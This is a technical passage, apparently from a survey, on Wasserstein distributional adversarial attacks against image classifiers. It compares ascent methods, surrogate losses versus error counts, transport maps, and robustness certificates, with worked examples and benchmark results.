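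Sinha and colleagues trained an ELU network on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, and found that the adversary's maximization problem was concave for 98% of the training points. When they halved the penalty on moving points during training, the problem was no longer concave for over 10% of them. So smooth activations help with small shifts, but for large ones the attack on a smooth network is a heuristic too, as they acknowledge.

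### Step size, restarts and signs of failure

Steps that are too long carry particles back and forth across a peak. For the penalty form, Cheng and colleagues derive a safe step size proportional to 1/(L + γ), so a network with sharper curvature needs shorter steps. Sinha and colleagues used 15 steps on a small synthetic problem and shrank the step size in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the step number. But Zheng and colleagues warn that very short steps tend to trap particles at poor local peaks that a longer step might have jumped over.

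Restarts are a more direct remedy. The program starts each particle from several random positions within the limit and keeps the result with the highest loss. In the three-unit example, a start chosen uniformly at random between −0.5 and 0.5 leads to the worst position 30% of the time, so ten such starts have about a 97% chance of finding it. But if an input had ten such features and all had to start on the right side, a single start would succeed about six times in a million.

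Zheng and colleagues attacked a defended MNIST model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), changing each image pixel by up to 0.3. A single run of PGD left the accuracy at about 92.5%, and 50 restarts on the secret version of the model lowered it to 89.49%. They also cite an experiment in which Madry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random positions. The runs reached distinct peaks with similar losses, which suggests that ordinary restarts often come close to the best result this kind of search can find. Restarts could still miss a higher peak that very few starting positions lead to.

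Some results show that the ascent has failed because they are mathematically impossible for a true worst case. A larger budget should never give a lower worst-case loss, and at the same budget a W_2 attack should never do less damage than a W_∞ attack, whose constraint is stricter. Yet one of Bai and colleagues' W_2 attacks left defended networks with an average accuracy of 79.00%, while a pointwise (W_∞) attack with the same budget reduced it to 57.66%. The main problem was that the W_2 attack used the ordinary DLR as its surrogate loss instead of the rectified version. Such comparisons have to use the same measure for both attacks, because a shift can raise the mean loss without causing more errors.

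In the penalty form, another useful check is the size of the remaining gradient, including the contribution from the penalty term. If it is still large, the ascent hasn't finished. Cheng and colleagues track it for the whole batch. When it is close to zero, the particles have stopped, but they may have stopped at a poor local maximum or on a flat stretch where the network's gradient vanishes.

### Particles that influence each other

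In the basic loop, the particles interact only through the shared budget, if at all. Zheng and colleagues' Distributionally Adversarial Attack (DAA), from 2018, was an early attempt to let each particle use its neighbours' gradients. It computes the direction

d_i = g_i + (c/M) × sum over j of [K_ij g_j + gradient of K_ij with respect to x_j]

where g_i is the loss gradient at particle i, M the number of particles in the batch, and c the strength of the interaction. The kernel K_ij = exp(−|x_i − x_j|²/h) is close to 1 for particles near each other and close to 0 for distant ones. The K_ij g_j terms add the gradients of nearby particles, while the gradient of K_ij pushes particles apart. The program then takes the sign of each entry of d_i, makes a step and clips the result, as in PGD. With c = 0 or a single particle, the method is ordinary PGD.

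Every particle interacts with every other, so the cost of the interaction grows with the square of their number. Zheng and colleagues kept it manageable by working in batches of 100 to 200 images and reshuffling them between rounds. They compared the method with PGD on models that had been through adversarial training:

| Data | Largest pixel change | Random starts | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under DAA |
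|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 50 | 89.49% | 88.79% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.2 | 10 | 68.54% | 65.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | none | 45.09% | 44.98% |

Both attacks limit each image separately, so the worst perturbation of one image doesn't depend on the others. The interaction can therefore improve the search, but it doesn't make the strongest possible attack any stronger. The gains on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST show that PGD had missed some successful perturbations despite its restarts. On CIFAR-10 there was almost no gain, and Zheng and colleagues suspect this is because the images are too complex and too sparse for a sample to represent the underlying distribution well.

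The repulsion also doesn't follow from the stated objective, which increases with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the shifted distribution and a reference distribution. Maximising that divergence would make the particles concentrate, so the repulsive term has the wrong sign. The experiments therefore support the update rule but not the theory behind it.

### Transport maps that move unseen points

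The methods so far produce only a new position for each data point, so the program has to run the ascent again for each new image. Alternatively, one can train a second neural network as the transport map, which can then move any input.

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, build such a map, called FlowDRO, from a velocity field. A neural network v(x, t) gives the velocity of a point at position x and time t, and following the velocity from time 0 to time 1 gives the shifted position T(x). Training adjusts the network to maximise

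average of [loss at T(x) − γ|T(x) − x|²/2]

over the data. For larger shifts, the program trains several networks in sequence, which Xu and colleagues call blocks. After the first block has learned to move the data, the second learns to move its output, and so on. Each block penalises only the movement it adds, as in the repeated proximal steps of the previous section. The price in each block therefore controls the total budget only indirectly.

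The computation grows in proportion to the number of points. If the program divides each block's time into S intervals, a standard integration method evaluates the velocity network 4S times per point in each block. The older exact approach solves a linear program whose number of variables grows with the square of the number of points, and Xu and colleagues consider this approach impractical for thousands of points.

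They tested the map on CIFAR-10 with three blocks. The attack operated on codes of 192 numbers from an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They then compared it with PGD attacks that changed the test images by the same average squared distance:

| Attack | Mean loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 87.02% |
| PGD, straight-line distance | 6.22 | 61.44% |
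| PGD, largest pixel change | 10.51 | 41.57% |
| FlowDRO | 32.32 | 24.22% |

The gap is large, but it can't be attributed to the map alone. FlowDRO also has an advantage because it is a distributional attack, whereas PGD is pointwise. Part of the damage may come from the autoencoder, since compressing and reconstructing an image changes it even without an attack.

The straight-line PGD result also looks too weak. Perturbations that change every pixel by up to the same amount have similar straight-line lengths across images. An attack that searches all perturbations of that length should do at least as much damage as one limited to equal per-pixel changes, yet straight-line PGD left accuracy about 20 percentage points higher. This suggests the search was poor, and a better-tuned baseline would probably narrow the gap.

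Cheng and colleagues separate the ascent from the learning of the map. For each batch, their program:

1. moves each stored particle one step up the loss minus the price of its movement;
2. updates the classifier by one step, if it is also training against the attack;
3. trains the map to reduce the average squared distance between T(x_i) and the current position of particle i.

The map is trained on the particles while the ascent is still moving them. Its training target is simple because it only has to reproduce the positions that the ascent supplies.

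In a regression test with 200 two-dimensional points, Cheng and colleagues compared taking one particle step per model update with solving each particle's problem almost exactly at every update. Both methods reached the same solution, the first with 751 gradient evaluations and the second with 1,078. The difference was limited because the second method started each search from the previous solution, and it needed up to 8 evaluations per update at the beginning but only about one near the end.

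For MNIST, Cheng and colleagues ran the particles on 1,000 training images, each encoded as 32 numbers by an autoencoder, and trained the map on 20,000 batches. The map then gradually changed the digits in unseen test images into other digits. They found that the paths of these images looked similar to those of their nearest neighbours in the training set. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how much lower the loss is with the map than with running the ascent on each test image.

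Using a map requires training another network and adds another source of error. The worst-case shift may also contain jumps that a continuous map cannot reproduce. In the running example at a price of 1/6, the best destination for a point that starts just below margin 3 is about −2.58, across the boundary, while for a point that starts just above 3 it is about 2.58. A continuous map has to stretch the short interval around 3 across the whole gap, so it places some points between the two peaks.

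Training in an autoencoder's code space also changes what the budget measures. Cheng and colleagues argue that distances between codes reflect differences in content better than distances between pixels do. But a budget in code space doesn't correspond to a fixed budget in pixels, so results from the two spaces are not directly comparable.

### Ascent with noise

Xu and Zhu add random noise to each step. Their method solves a version of the problem with entropy regularisation, which rewards the adversary for spreading a data point's probability over many destinations instead of sending it all to one. With a price γ on squared distance, the step becomes

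x_{k+1} = x_k + η × [gradient at x_k − γ(x_k − x_0)] + √(2ηT) × random noise

The noise comes from a standard normal distribution, and the temperature T sets its strength. This is a form of Langevin sampling, a method for drawing samples from complicated distributions. For small steps and long runs, the density of a particle's positions becomes proportional to exp((loss − movement penalty)/T). Particles therefore spend most of their time near high peaks but can cross the valleys between them. Without noise, the step is the same as Sinha and colleagues'.

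In the running example, with a movement penalty of 1/6, ordinary ascent from the point at margin 3 finds only the nearer of two equally high peaks, although the valley between them is just 0.115 deep. If the program instead starts many noisy copies there, about half of them end up on each side of the boundary in the long run, so the method can split a point's mass without a special rule.

How long this takes depends on the temperature. At T = 0.1, the density in the valley is about a third of that at the peaks, and copies cross easily. At T = 0.01, the density in the valley is only about 1/100,000 of that at the peaks, so almost every copy would stay on the side where it started for a very long time.

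A higher temperature also moves particles further in directions that don't affect the loss. In each such direction, the displacement settles at a standard deviation of √(T/γ), which is about 0.77 per feature when T = 0.1 and γ = 1/6. A CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, would end up a distance of about 43 from its starting point if nothing else confined it, and most of that movement would not help the adversary. The program also has to run several copies of each data point to represent its spread, which multiplies the number of gradients it computes.

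Xu and Zhu propose two other samplers to make the search more efficient. The first adds a birth-death rule that removes copies with a low penalised loss and duplicates copies with a high one after the noisy steps.

 This shifts probability between peaks without each copy having to cross the valley between them, although at least one copy must reach the better peak first. The second, Stein variational gradient descent, replaces the noise with interactions between copies of the same data point. Like Zheng and colleagues' method, it uses a kernel to push copies apart, but here the repulsion follows from the objective, since entropy increases as the copies spread out.

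The samplers also produce a series of distributions before the final one. If the last samples look unrealistic, Xu and Zhu suggest using an earlier distribution from the same run instead of starting again with a higher penalty on moving samples.

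## Does raising the loss also raise the number of errors?

An adversary can raise the mean loss considerably without causing any new errors. In the running example, the adversary that maximises logistic loss with a W_2 budget of 0.5 uses two-thirds of its total squared distance to move the point at margin −1, which the classifier already gets wrong. The mean loss rises from 0.543 to 0.784, but the points at 0.6 and 0.8 stay on the correct side of the boundary, so the error rate remains one in four.

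An adversary that maximises errors rather than loss leaves the misclassified point where it is and moves the points at 0.6 and 0.8 to the boundary. The squared distances, 0.36 and 0.64, add up to 1, which uses the whole budget. If ties count as errors, the error rate rises to three in four, but the mean loss reaches only 0.687.

The table compares the exact worst cases for four objectives at this budget. The last column gives the smallest W_2 budget at which each adversary makes the classifier misclassify one more whole point.

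| Objective | Move from −1 | Move from 0.6 | Move from 0.8 | Move from 3 | Mean logistic loss | Error rate | Budget for a new error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss | 0.817 | 0.436 | 0.375 | 0.047 | 0.784 | 25% | 0.66 |
| Margin loss | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.745 | 25% | 0.60 |
| Rectified margin loss | 0 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.667 | 25% | 0.52 |
| Number of errors | 0 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.687 | 75% | 0.30 |

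The rectified margin loss pushes the point at margin 3 as hard as the two points near the decision boundary, so the adversary uses a third of its budget on a point that cannot cross the boundary.

### Errors as a knapsack problem

Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, reduce the worst-case error rate to one number per data point. This is d_i, the distance from the point to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong, with the label held fixed. It is zero for a point that is already misclassified. Moving a point part of the way gains nothing, and moving it past the nearest error wastes budget, so the adversary only has to decide how much of each point's probability to send there. If v_i is that amount, the problem for n equally weighted points is

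maximise the sum of v_i, subject to 0 ≤ v_i ≤ 1/n and (sum of d_i^p v_i) ≤ ε^p

This is a fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity with divisible goods such as rice or flour. Here every unit of probability moved adds one unit of error, but some units use more of the budget than others. The best strategy is to move the points closest to an error first and continue in order of distance until the budget runs out. The last point may have to be split, with only part of its probability moved.

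With a budget of 0.5, the worst-case error rate in the running example is 25% under W_∞, because the nearest correctly classified point is 0.6 from the boundary. The rate is 75% under W_2 and 80% under W_1. Under W_1, moving the points at 0.6 and 0.8 to the boundary uses 0.35, and the remaining 0.15 moves a fifth of the point at margin 3.

The penalty form shows why these moves look so different from those of the logistic-loss adversary. If movement costs t × distance^p, an error is worth causing only when t d_i^p is below 1, so a point either goes all the way or stays put. Under logistic loss every point moves at least a little, because a small enough move always gains more loss than it costs. Blanchet and Murthy's duality theorem then gives

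worst-case error rate = the smallest value over t of [t ε^p + average of max(0, 1 − t d_i^p)]

For small budgets, the increase in the error rate depends only on the correctly classified point nearest the decision boundary. In the example, the error rate under W_1 rises by ε/0.6 until the budget reaches 0.15, when all of that point's mass has crossed the boundary. Under W_2 it rises by ε²/0.36, up to a budget of 0.3. The slope G, the initial rate at which the worst-case loss rises, depends on the gradients at all four points and does not indicate how the error rate changes.

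Ho-Nguyen and Wright also invert the formula to show that the worst-case error rate is at most ρ exactly when the adversary would need at least the whole budget to cause errors on the share ρ of the probability closest to misclassification. A classifier's resistance therefore depends on the points closest to misclassification, and extra distance for points that are already far away doesn't help.

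For a linear classifier, d_i is the margin divided by |θ|, or zero if the margin is negative. Multiplying all the weights by 10 leaves these distances unchanged, so the worst-case error rate, unlike the worst-case logistic loss, doesn't depend on the scale of the weights. Under W_1, the dual formula has the same structure as the regularised logistic regression of the earlier section, but with the ramp loss in place of the logistic loss. The ramp loss is 1 for every misclassified point, however badly it is misclassified, then falls linearly as the margin grows and is 0 beyond a cutoff.

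For a neural network, there is no simple formula for d_i, so an attack has to search for nearby errors. The number of errors can't guide this search because it changes only when a point crosses the boundary, and its gradient is zero everywhere else. Attacks therefore use gradient ascent on a surrogate loss.

### The highest loss within reach may not be an error

With two classes and a pointwise limit, logistic loss is a safe surrogate for the number of errors. The loss rises whenever the margin falls, so the position with the highest loss also has the lowest margin. If the classifier is correct there, it is correct everywhere within the limit. In the running example, the mismatch between loss and errors comes entirely from the shared budget.

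With more than two classes, cross-entropy can mislead an attack on even a single image. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, give an example that works as follows with ten classes. Suppose an attacker can move an image to either of two positions:

| Position | Probability of the true class | Highest rival | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
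|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | right |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | wrong |

At A, the model is unsure between all ten classes but still ranks the true one first. The attacker that maximises cross-entropy chooses A and misses the error at B. More steps or restarts would not help, because A has the higher loss. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also points out that an attack of this kind can fail even when it solves its optimisation problem perfectly.

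Robey and colleagues trace the failure to a difference between training and attacking. Cross-entropy divided by log 2 is an upper bound on the error, because it is at least 1 for every misclassified point and never negative. Training that lowers this bound also lowers the maximum possible error, but an adversary can raise the bound without causing more errors.

For pointwise attacks, their remedy is to maximise the margin loss. Its maximum within the limit is positive if the attacker can cause an error and negative if no error is possible, so maximising it solves the error problem exactly, provided the search finds the maximum. Their attack, BETA, runs a separate ascent towards each rival class and keeps the best result.

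On nine defended CIFAR-10 networks, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, 30 steps of BETA left accuracy between 0.03 and 0.17 percentage points above the result of AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard combination of four attacks. AutoAttack used 100 steps per attack and five restarts. Two of its attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step sizes, one looks for the nearest error, and one searches at random without gradients.

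The comparison supports targeting one rival class at a time more than it supports the margin loss in particular. Projected gradient descent with a targeted form of the DLR loss also targets individual rival classes, and with the same 30 steps it matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine networks.

Under a shared budget, the margin loss no longer has its guarantee, because an adversary using it pushes misclassified points as hard as correctly classified ones. As a result, the adversary causes no new errors in the running example.

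### Leaving misclassified points alone

The rectified DLR loss of Bai and colleagues has zero gradient on images that are already misclassified. An image therefore stops moving once it crosses the decision boundary during the attack, which leaves more of the budget for images that are still classified correctly.

The tests used networks from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10. The table gives the networks' average accuracy after each attack, for two ways of measuring the change to an image.

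| Attack | Budget | Largest pixel change, 8/255 | Straight-line distance, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | W_∞ | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| Cross-entropy | W_2 | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| DLR | W_2 | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| Rectified DLR | W_2 | 45.46% | 61.69% |

With the limit on pixel changes, W_2 attacks that use cross-entropy or DLR leave the classifier more accurate than AutoAttack does. The strongest possible W_2 attack would leave it no more accurate than AutoAttack does, because the W_2 budget is looser. Only the rectified loss uses that looser budget to lower accuracy further than AutoAttack.

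Cross-entropy has large gradients at confidently misclassified images, so under W_2 the adversary uses much of its budget on them. DLR is probably worse because it has no upper limit on misclassified images. It lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image, but for a misclassified one the denominator, the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, can be close to zero. If the top three logits are 2, 1.9 and 1.8 and the true class has 0, the loss is 10, and small changes to the image can change it greatly.

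Accuracy under a pointwise attack is also a poor guide to accuracy under a distributional one. The network listed as Chen2020Adversarial classified 51.56% of images correctly under the pointwise attack at 8/255 and 29.66% under the W_2 attack. Andriushchenko2020Understanding was less accurate under the pointwise attack (43.93%) but more accurate under the W_2 attack (37.86%). This can happen when a network has few images within 8/255 of an error but many just outside that distance, where only the W_2 adversary can reach them. Some of the difference may also come from how well the attack searched each network.

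Bai and colleagues reason that an effective attack should push harder on images far from the boundary, since they have further to go. In the knapsack solution, the adversary does move the point at 0.8 further than the one at 0.6, but it does not move the point at 3 at all. A gradient step on the rectified loss has no such cutoff, so it still uses some of the budget on images that never cross the boundary.

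### Which losses rank models as the error rate does

A developer who compares two models may only need to know which is more robust. It would then be enough for the worst-case loss to put models in the same order as the worst-case error rate, even if the attack behind it caused few errors. Le and colleagues prove that for this to hold on every sample, at every budget and for every pair of models, the loss must have the form

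loss = b_y + a × (1 if the prediction is wrong, 0 if it is right)

where a is positive and the offset b_y may depend only on the true label. In other words, the loss must be the error count in disguise. The result holds for every order p from 1 to infinity.

One direction of the proof is short. The adversary can't change labels, so the offsets add the same constant to every model's worst-case loss. The rest of that loss is *a* times the worst-case error rate, so worst-case loss and worst-case error rate rank the models in the same order.

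For the other direction, suppose that a loss assigns different values to two correct predictions, as the logistic loss does for margins of 3 and 0.1. If one model has a margin of 3 on 90% of the data and −1 on the remaining 10%, and another has a margin of 0.1 everywhere, only the first makes errors, but its mean loss is lower, at about 0.175 compared with 0.644. Similar constructions show that the loss must be the same for all wrong predictions with a given label, and that the difference between the losses for wrong and correct predictions must be the same for all labels.

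These examples involve no movement, so Le and colleagues extend them to include the adversary. They place the data points very far apart and keep each model's scores constant in a large ball around each point. Under W_∞, no mass can leave its ball. For finite p, mass that leaves has to travel at least half the separation Λ, so the share that leaves is at most (2ε/Λ)^p. When Λ is large enough, the adversary has almost no effect and the counterexamples still hold. A variant of the proof covers inputs with a bounded range, such as pixels.

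A second theorem shows that worst-case loss can badly misrank models. For any budget, there is a sample and two models where one has perfect accuracy under the worst shift and the other has almost none, but the perfect one has the higher worst-case loss. The theorem covers cross-entropy, hinge, margin and DLR losses. The rectified margin loss also meets the theorem's condition, because it still rewards a larger margin on correct predictions.

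The construction is simple enough to check by hand. Take a W_2 budget of 0.5 and put all the data at a single point.

- The fragile model is right everywhere with a margin of 10, except at one input 0.527 away, where it has a tie. The adversary can afford to send 90% of the mass there, since 0.9 × 0.527² is 0.25, the square of the budget. The worst-case error rate is 90%, and the worst-case loss is 0.9 × 0.693, or about 0.624.
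- The robust model has a margin of 0.1 everywhere. No shift can make it wrong, but its loss is always 0.644.

The loss penalises the robust model for its low confidence more than it penalises the fragile one for its errors.

Both theorems allow any scoring function, including one that fails at an isolated input, so they don't show how often the ranking goes wrong for trained networks. Le and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 with eight other CIFAR-10 networks. On the ordinary test set, one of the eight had higher accuracy under attack than the ResNet-18 but also higher cross-entropy, at every order they tested. For each of the eight pairs, they also found an image on which the two measures disagree completely, with one model always right and the other always wrong. They chose those images to produce the disagreement, so this experiment shows that trained networks can behave like the models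 in the theorems but doesn't measure how common this is.

If the adversary redraws the labels instead of keeping them fixed, raising the loss can lower the expected number of errors. The lender's model from the earlier sections predicts that an applicant with income 1 and debt 2 will repay, and this prediction is wrong with probability 0.731. One step along the redrawn-label gradient raises income to 1.27 and debt to 2.20. The expected loss rises from 1.04 to 1.16 because the model becomes more confident that the applicant will repay. But the applicant's actual chance of repaying also rises slightly, because the extra income outweighs the extra debt, so the probability of an error falls to 0.717.

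### Finding the errors first, then spending the budget

Le and colleagues' attack first lists possible destinations for each data point, always including its original position. It then decides how much of each point's mass to send to each destination. With the destinations fixed, the number of errors and the budget used are both linear in these amounts, so a standard linear program finds the best allocation. When each point has only one misclassified destination on its list, this is the knapsack problem with estimated distances.

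Any existing attack can supply the destinations, but most of them look for a high loss within a limit and don't try to keep the move short. Le and colleagues therefore designed a search for nearby errors:

1. For each correctly classified image, select the rival classes with the highest logits: three for CIFAR-10, five for CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ten for ImageNet (a larger collection with 1,000 classes).
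2. For each rival, take up to 16 steps of length ε/4 in the direction that most raises the rival's logit relative to the true class's.
3. At the first error, go back and forth between the last correct position and the wrong one, halving the interval eight times to locate the boundary.
4. Keep the closest error found for any rival.

The halving matters because under W_2 the budget used grows with the square of the distance. An attack that reports an error at a distance of 8/255, when the boundary is 4/255 away, overstates the budget needed for that error by a factor of four. When Le and colleagues added this refinement to the destinations from four existing attacks, average accuracy under W_1 and W_2 fell by a further 3 to 20 percentage points.

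The ResNet-18 classifies 84.59% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. With a W_2 budget of 8/255, Bai and colleagues' rectified attack, which sends each image to one destination, reduces this to 46.71%. The two-stage attack reduces it to 31.42% with destinations from the same rectified attack, and to 25.19% with destinations from the new search. Better allocation alone doesn't explain the drop from 46.71% to 31.42%, because the two-stage attack also had more destinations available, including the refined boundary points and results from runs with four times the budget.

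The pattern holds for all 18 models that Le and colleagues tested. The table gives average accuracies under W_2, with budgets of 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. The averages for the direct attack come from their results for individual models.

| Images | Models | Rectified attack, direct | Rectified attack, two-stage | New search, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 45.6% | 33.6% | 29.5% |
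| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 23.2% | 14.2% | 9.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 35.1% | 25.1% | 17.7% |

Under W_2, no other attack did better than the new search on any of the 18 models, although on one undefended network every two-stage attack reduced accuracy to zero. Under W_1, the new search had the lowest average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while an older attack that minimises the margin did slightly better on CIFAR-100, at 2.43% against 2.80%.

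Under W_∞, the second stage makes almost no difference because there is no shared budget to reallocate. The two-stage and direct versions differ by at most 0.06 percentage points on the three models where Le and colleagues compared them. On the ResNet-18 under W_∞, AutoAttack lowers accuracy further than the new search does, to 55.54% instead of 58.54%, but it took 104 minutes instead of 4.

All these accuracies are upper limits on the models' true worst-case accuracy, since the search may have missed closer errors. The 45.46% that Bai and colleagues reported in 2023 is also best read as an upper limit, because it came from an early attack that later ones have clearly outperformed.

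### What a smooth loss is still good for

An attack that maximises errors still needs a smooth function to find them. Le and colleagues' search follows the gradient of a logit difference, and the program uses the error count only when it checks whether a point has crossed the decision boundary and when it allocates probability mass. They conclude that surrogate losses should guide the search for places to move points, and that the number of errors should determine how those places are used.

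The logistic loss divided by log 2 is never below the error count, so dividing the worst-case loss by log 2 also gives an upper limit on the worst-case error rate. This limit tends to be loose. With a W_2 budget of 0.24, the running example has a worst-case loss of 0.653, which limits the error rate to 94%, while the knapsack solution gives 41%. At a budget of 0.5, the limit is above 100% and therefore useless.

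The error count also doesn't reflect confidence, which matters when people act on a model's probabilities. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) study attacks that change a classifier's confidence but not its predicted label, so accuracy stays the same. The most damaging version makes the model as confident as possible where it is wrong and as unsure as possible where it is right. They measure the harm by the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. For a model with accuracy q and K classes, the attack can raise this error to as much as 1 − q/K. With 90% accuracy and 100 classes, that is 0.991 on a scale from 0 to 1.

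The logistic-loss adversary moves points so that the model becomes more confident in its wrong predictions and less confident in its correct ones. In the running example, at a W_2 budget of 0.5, the model's confidence in its one wrong prediction rises from 0.73 to 0.86, while its confidence in the two correct predictions nearest the boundary falls from 0.65 and 0.69 to 0.54 and 0.60. An adversary that counts errors would measure no damage, because the same predictions are still wrong. But a hospital that sends only low-confidence scans to a radiologist would then check the correct diagnoses and let the wrong ones through.

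However, some harmful changes in confidence don't raise the logistic loss. Obadinma and colleagues also test attacks that make a model overconfident, and on correctly classified inputs these attacks lower the loss. An adversary that moves samples to raise the loss would never produce them, even though a model that is right 70% of the time and reports 99% confidence can badly mislead its users.

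## What does the worst-case distribution show about a model's weak points?

To find where a model is weak, an analyst has to look at how the loss grows with the adversary's budget and where the adversary moved the data points, because a single worst-case loss doesn't show this. Both results depend on the labels, distances and kinds of shift that the adversary uses, and few studies have checked them against real changes in data.

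### The curve of loss against budget

Running the ascent at several budgets gives a curve of worst-case loss against budget. The running example has these values under W_2 with fixed labels. The last column is for an adversary that tries to raise the number of errors instead of the logistic loss.

| Budget | Worst-case loss | Slope of the loss curve | Worst-case error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.543 | 0.44 | 25% |
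| 0.25 | 0.658 | 0.48 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.784 | 0.53 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.067 | 0.61 | 83% |
| 2 | 1.751 | 0.75 | 100% |

The penalty form also gives the slope of the curve of worst-case loss against budget, with no extra computation. If the penalty for a move is γ/2 times the squared distance, the slope at each budget is γ times that budget. For example, when γ is 1.053 and the budget is 0.5, the slope is about 0.53. A few runs with different values of γ are therefore enough to sketch the whole curve.

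The error rate climbs quickly up to a budget of 0.5, which is just enough to move the points at 0.6 and 0.8 to the boundary. It then rises slowly because the last correctly classified point is 3 away. A flat stretch in the error curve thus indicates a gap in the points' distances from the boundary, but the loss curve has no such bend.

The slope at zero budget is G, the root-mean-square length of the input gradients, and computing it takes one backward pass per point. Gotoh and colleagues point out that one model can have a lower ordinary loss but a higher slope than another, so that their curves cross. They suggest plotting ordinary loss against slope and choosing among the models that no other model beats on both. The curves of the running classifier and its half-weight version cross at a budget of about 0.08. The slope also depends on the kind of shift. For total variation, where the adversary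 reweights the sample's own points, it is the gap between the highest and lowest loss, which is 1.26 in the running example.

A related score measures how far the points move when the penalty for moving them is fixed. A model with small gradients near its data gets a low score. Sinha and colleagues computed this score, the average squared distance, for five MNIST networks that they had trained in different ways. All five were at least 99% accurate on ordinary test images, but their scores differed by orders of magnitude. The score can therefore distinguish between models with similar test accuracy, although part of the difference may come from how confident the networks are.

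### Which points move, and in which direction

The logistic-loss adversary uses most of its budget on the misclassified point, so an analyst who groups the moved points by, say, age or hospital should check why a group moved far. The model may already misclassify its members, which the group's error rate would show without any ascent. If the members are correctly classified but close to the boundary, the ascent reveals a weakness that the error rate does not show.

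Blanchet and colleagues show how much the worst-case distribution depends on what the adversary can change. They trained a logistic regression on 200 points from two clusters and looked for the smallest perturbation that raised its mean loss from 0.1 to 0.5. An adversary that could only reweight points put most of the weight on a few near the boundary. One that could only move points pushed many of them a long way. One that could do both moved points moderately and concentrated the weight less. When the target was an error rate of 30% instead of a loss, all the perturbed points ended up near the boundary.

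The directions are less informative for a linear classifier with fixed labels, because every point moves along the weight vector θ, which is already known. For a neural network, the analyst has to summarise thousands of different displacements. *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (2022) treats a transport map from old data to new as an explanation of an observed shift, and notes that analysts usually just compare the averages of the two data sets. Those averages can hide most of the movement. If the points at −1 and 0.6 have positive labels and the points at 0.8 and 3 have negative ones, the average distance moved is 0.42, but the average displacement along θ is only −0.21, because the two classes move in opposite directions. Separate averages for each class, −0.63 and +0.21, show both movements.

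Another option is to let the adversary move only one feature. If the running classifier has weights 0.8 and 0.6, the adversary needs a W_2 budget of 0.5 to reach a 75% error rate when it can move both features, 0.63 when it can move only the first, and 0.83 when it can move only the second. The classifier is therefore more sensitive to the first feature.

Blanchet and colleagues applied this idea to census data from California. For each feature, they computed the smallest perturbation that raised an income model's error rate to 40%, allowing changes only to that feature and the weights of the records. The indicator for "American Indian" was among the five most sensitive features of both a logistic regression and a small neural network. The network's accuracy was 82% overall but 72% for the racial group with the lowest accuracy. They take this as support for the method, but it is only suggestive,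 because a feature's influence on predictions is a different quantity from a group's accuracy. The perturbed records can also be impossible. If each racial category has its own yes/no feature, changing only one gives a person two categories or none.

### Attacks and certificates

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss within the shift budget, and a certificate gives an upper bound. If the two bounds are close, the analyst knows the worst-case loss almost exactly. If they are far apart, either the attack missed a more damaging shift or the certificate is loose.

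Sinha and colleagues derive a certificate from duality, the theorem that replaces the budget with a price. It covers shifts away from the population that the data came from, as well as shifts away from the sample:

worst-case loss ≤ γε²/2 + (1/n) × sum over i of max over x of [loss(x, y_i) − γ|x − x_i|²/2] + sampling error

Duality holds for any starting distribution, so the bound applies to the population if the population average replaces the average over the n data points. The population average is unknown, but it is close to the sample average when n is large. The sampling error term covers the remaining difference with a chosen probability, for all models, movement penalties and budgets at once. The proof assumes that the loss has an upper limit, as it does when inputs are bounded.

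The certificate is tight at the price whose best moves use exactly the budget, because only the sampling error is then left as slack.

For large networks, the sampling error is a serious obstacle. It grows in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of weights. A network with a million weights and 60,000 training images has a √(d/n) of about 4, before any constants. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be too large for security-critical uses. They offer a version for a fixed test set, which needs no sampling error because it makes no claim about the population:

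average loss under a pointwise attack ≤ worst-case loss on the test set ≤ the first two terms, computed on the test set

For the four points, with a budget of 0.5 and a price of 2, this places the worst case between 0.745 and 0.845.

Two experiments compared the certificate with the worst-case loss on test data. The first used a small network on two-dimensional points, labelled by whether they lay inside or outside a ring-shaped gap around the origin. The second used a convolutional network on MNIST, and both networks had smooth activations. Solving the penalty form on the test points with a range of penalty weights gave a curve of worst-case test loss. The certificate stayed above this curve in both experiments. On the synthetic data, it was almost tight near the budget that the adversary had used on the training points, and looser elsewhere.

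However, the plots leave out the sampling error, so they test only the duality part of the guarantee. The ascent may also have missed the maximum for the 2% of MNIST training images where the problem wasn't concave, which would make the plotted limit too low.

### A fast estimate of the accuracy that survives

Bai and colleagues estimate how much of its accuracy a classifier keeps, without running a full attack. Write V(ε) for the worst-case loss at budget ε and L_wrong for the mean loss on points that the model already misclassifies. Their lower bound is

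share of accuracy kept ≥ (L_wrong − V(ε)) / (L_wrong − V(0))

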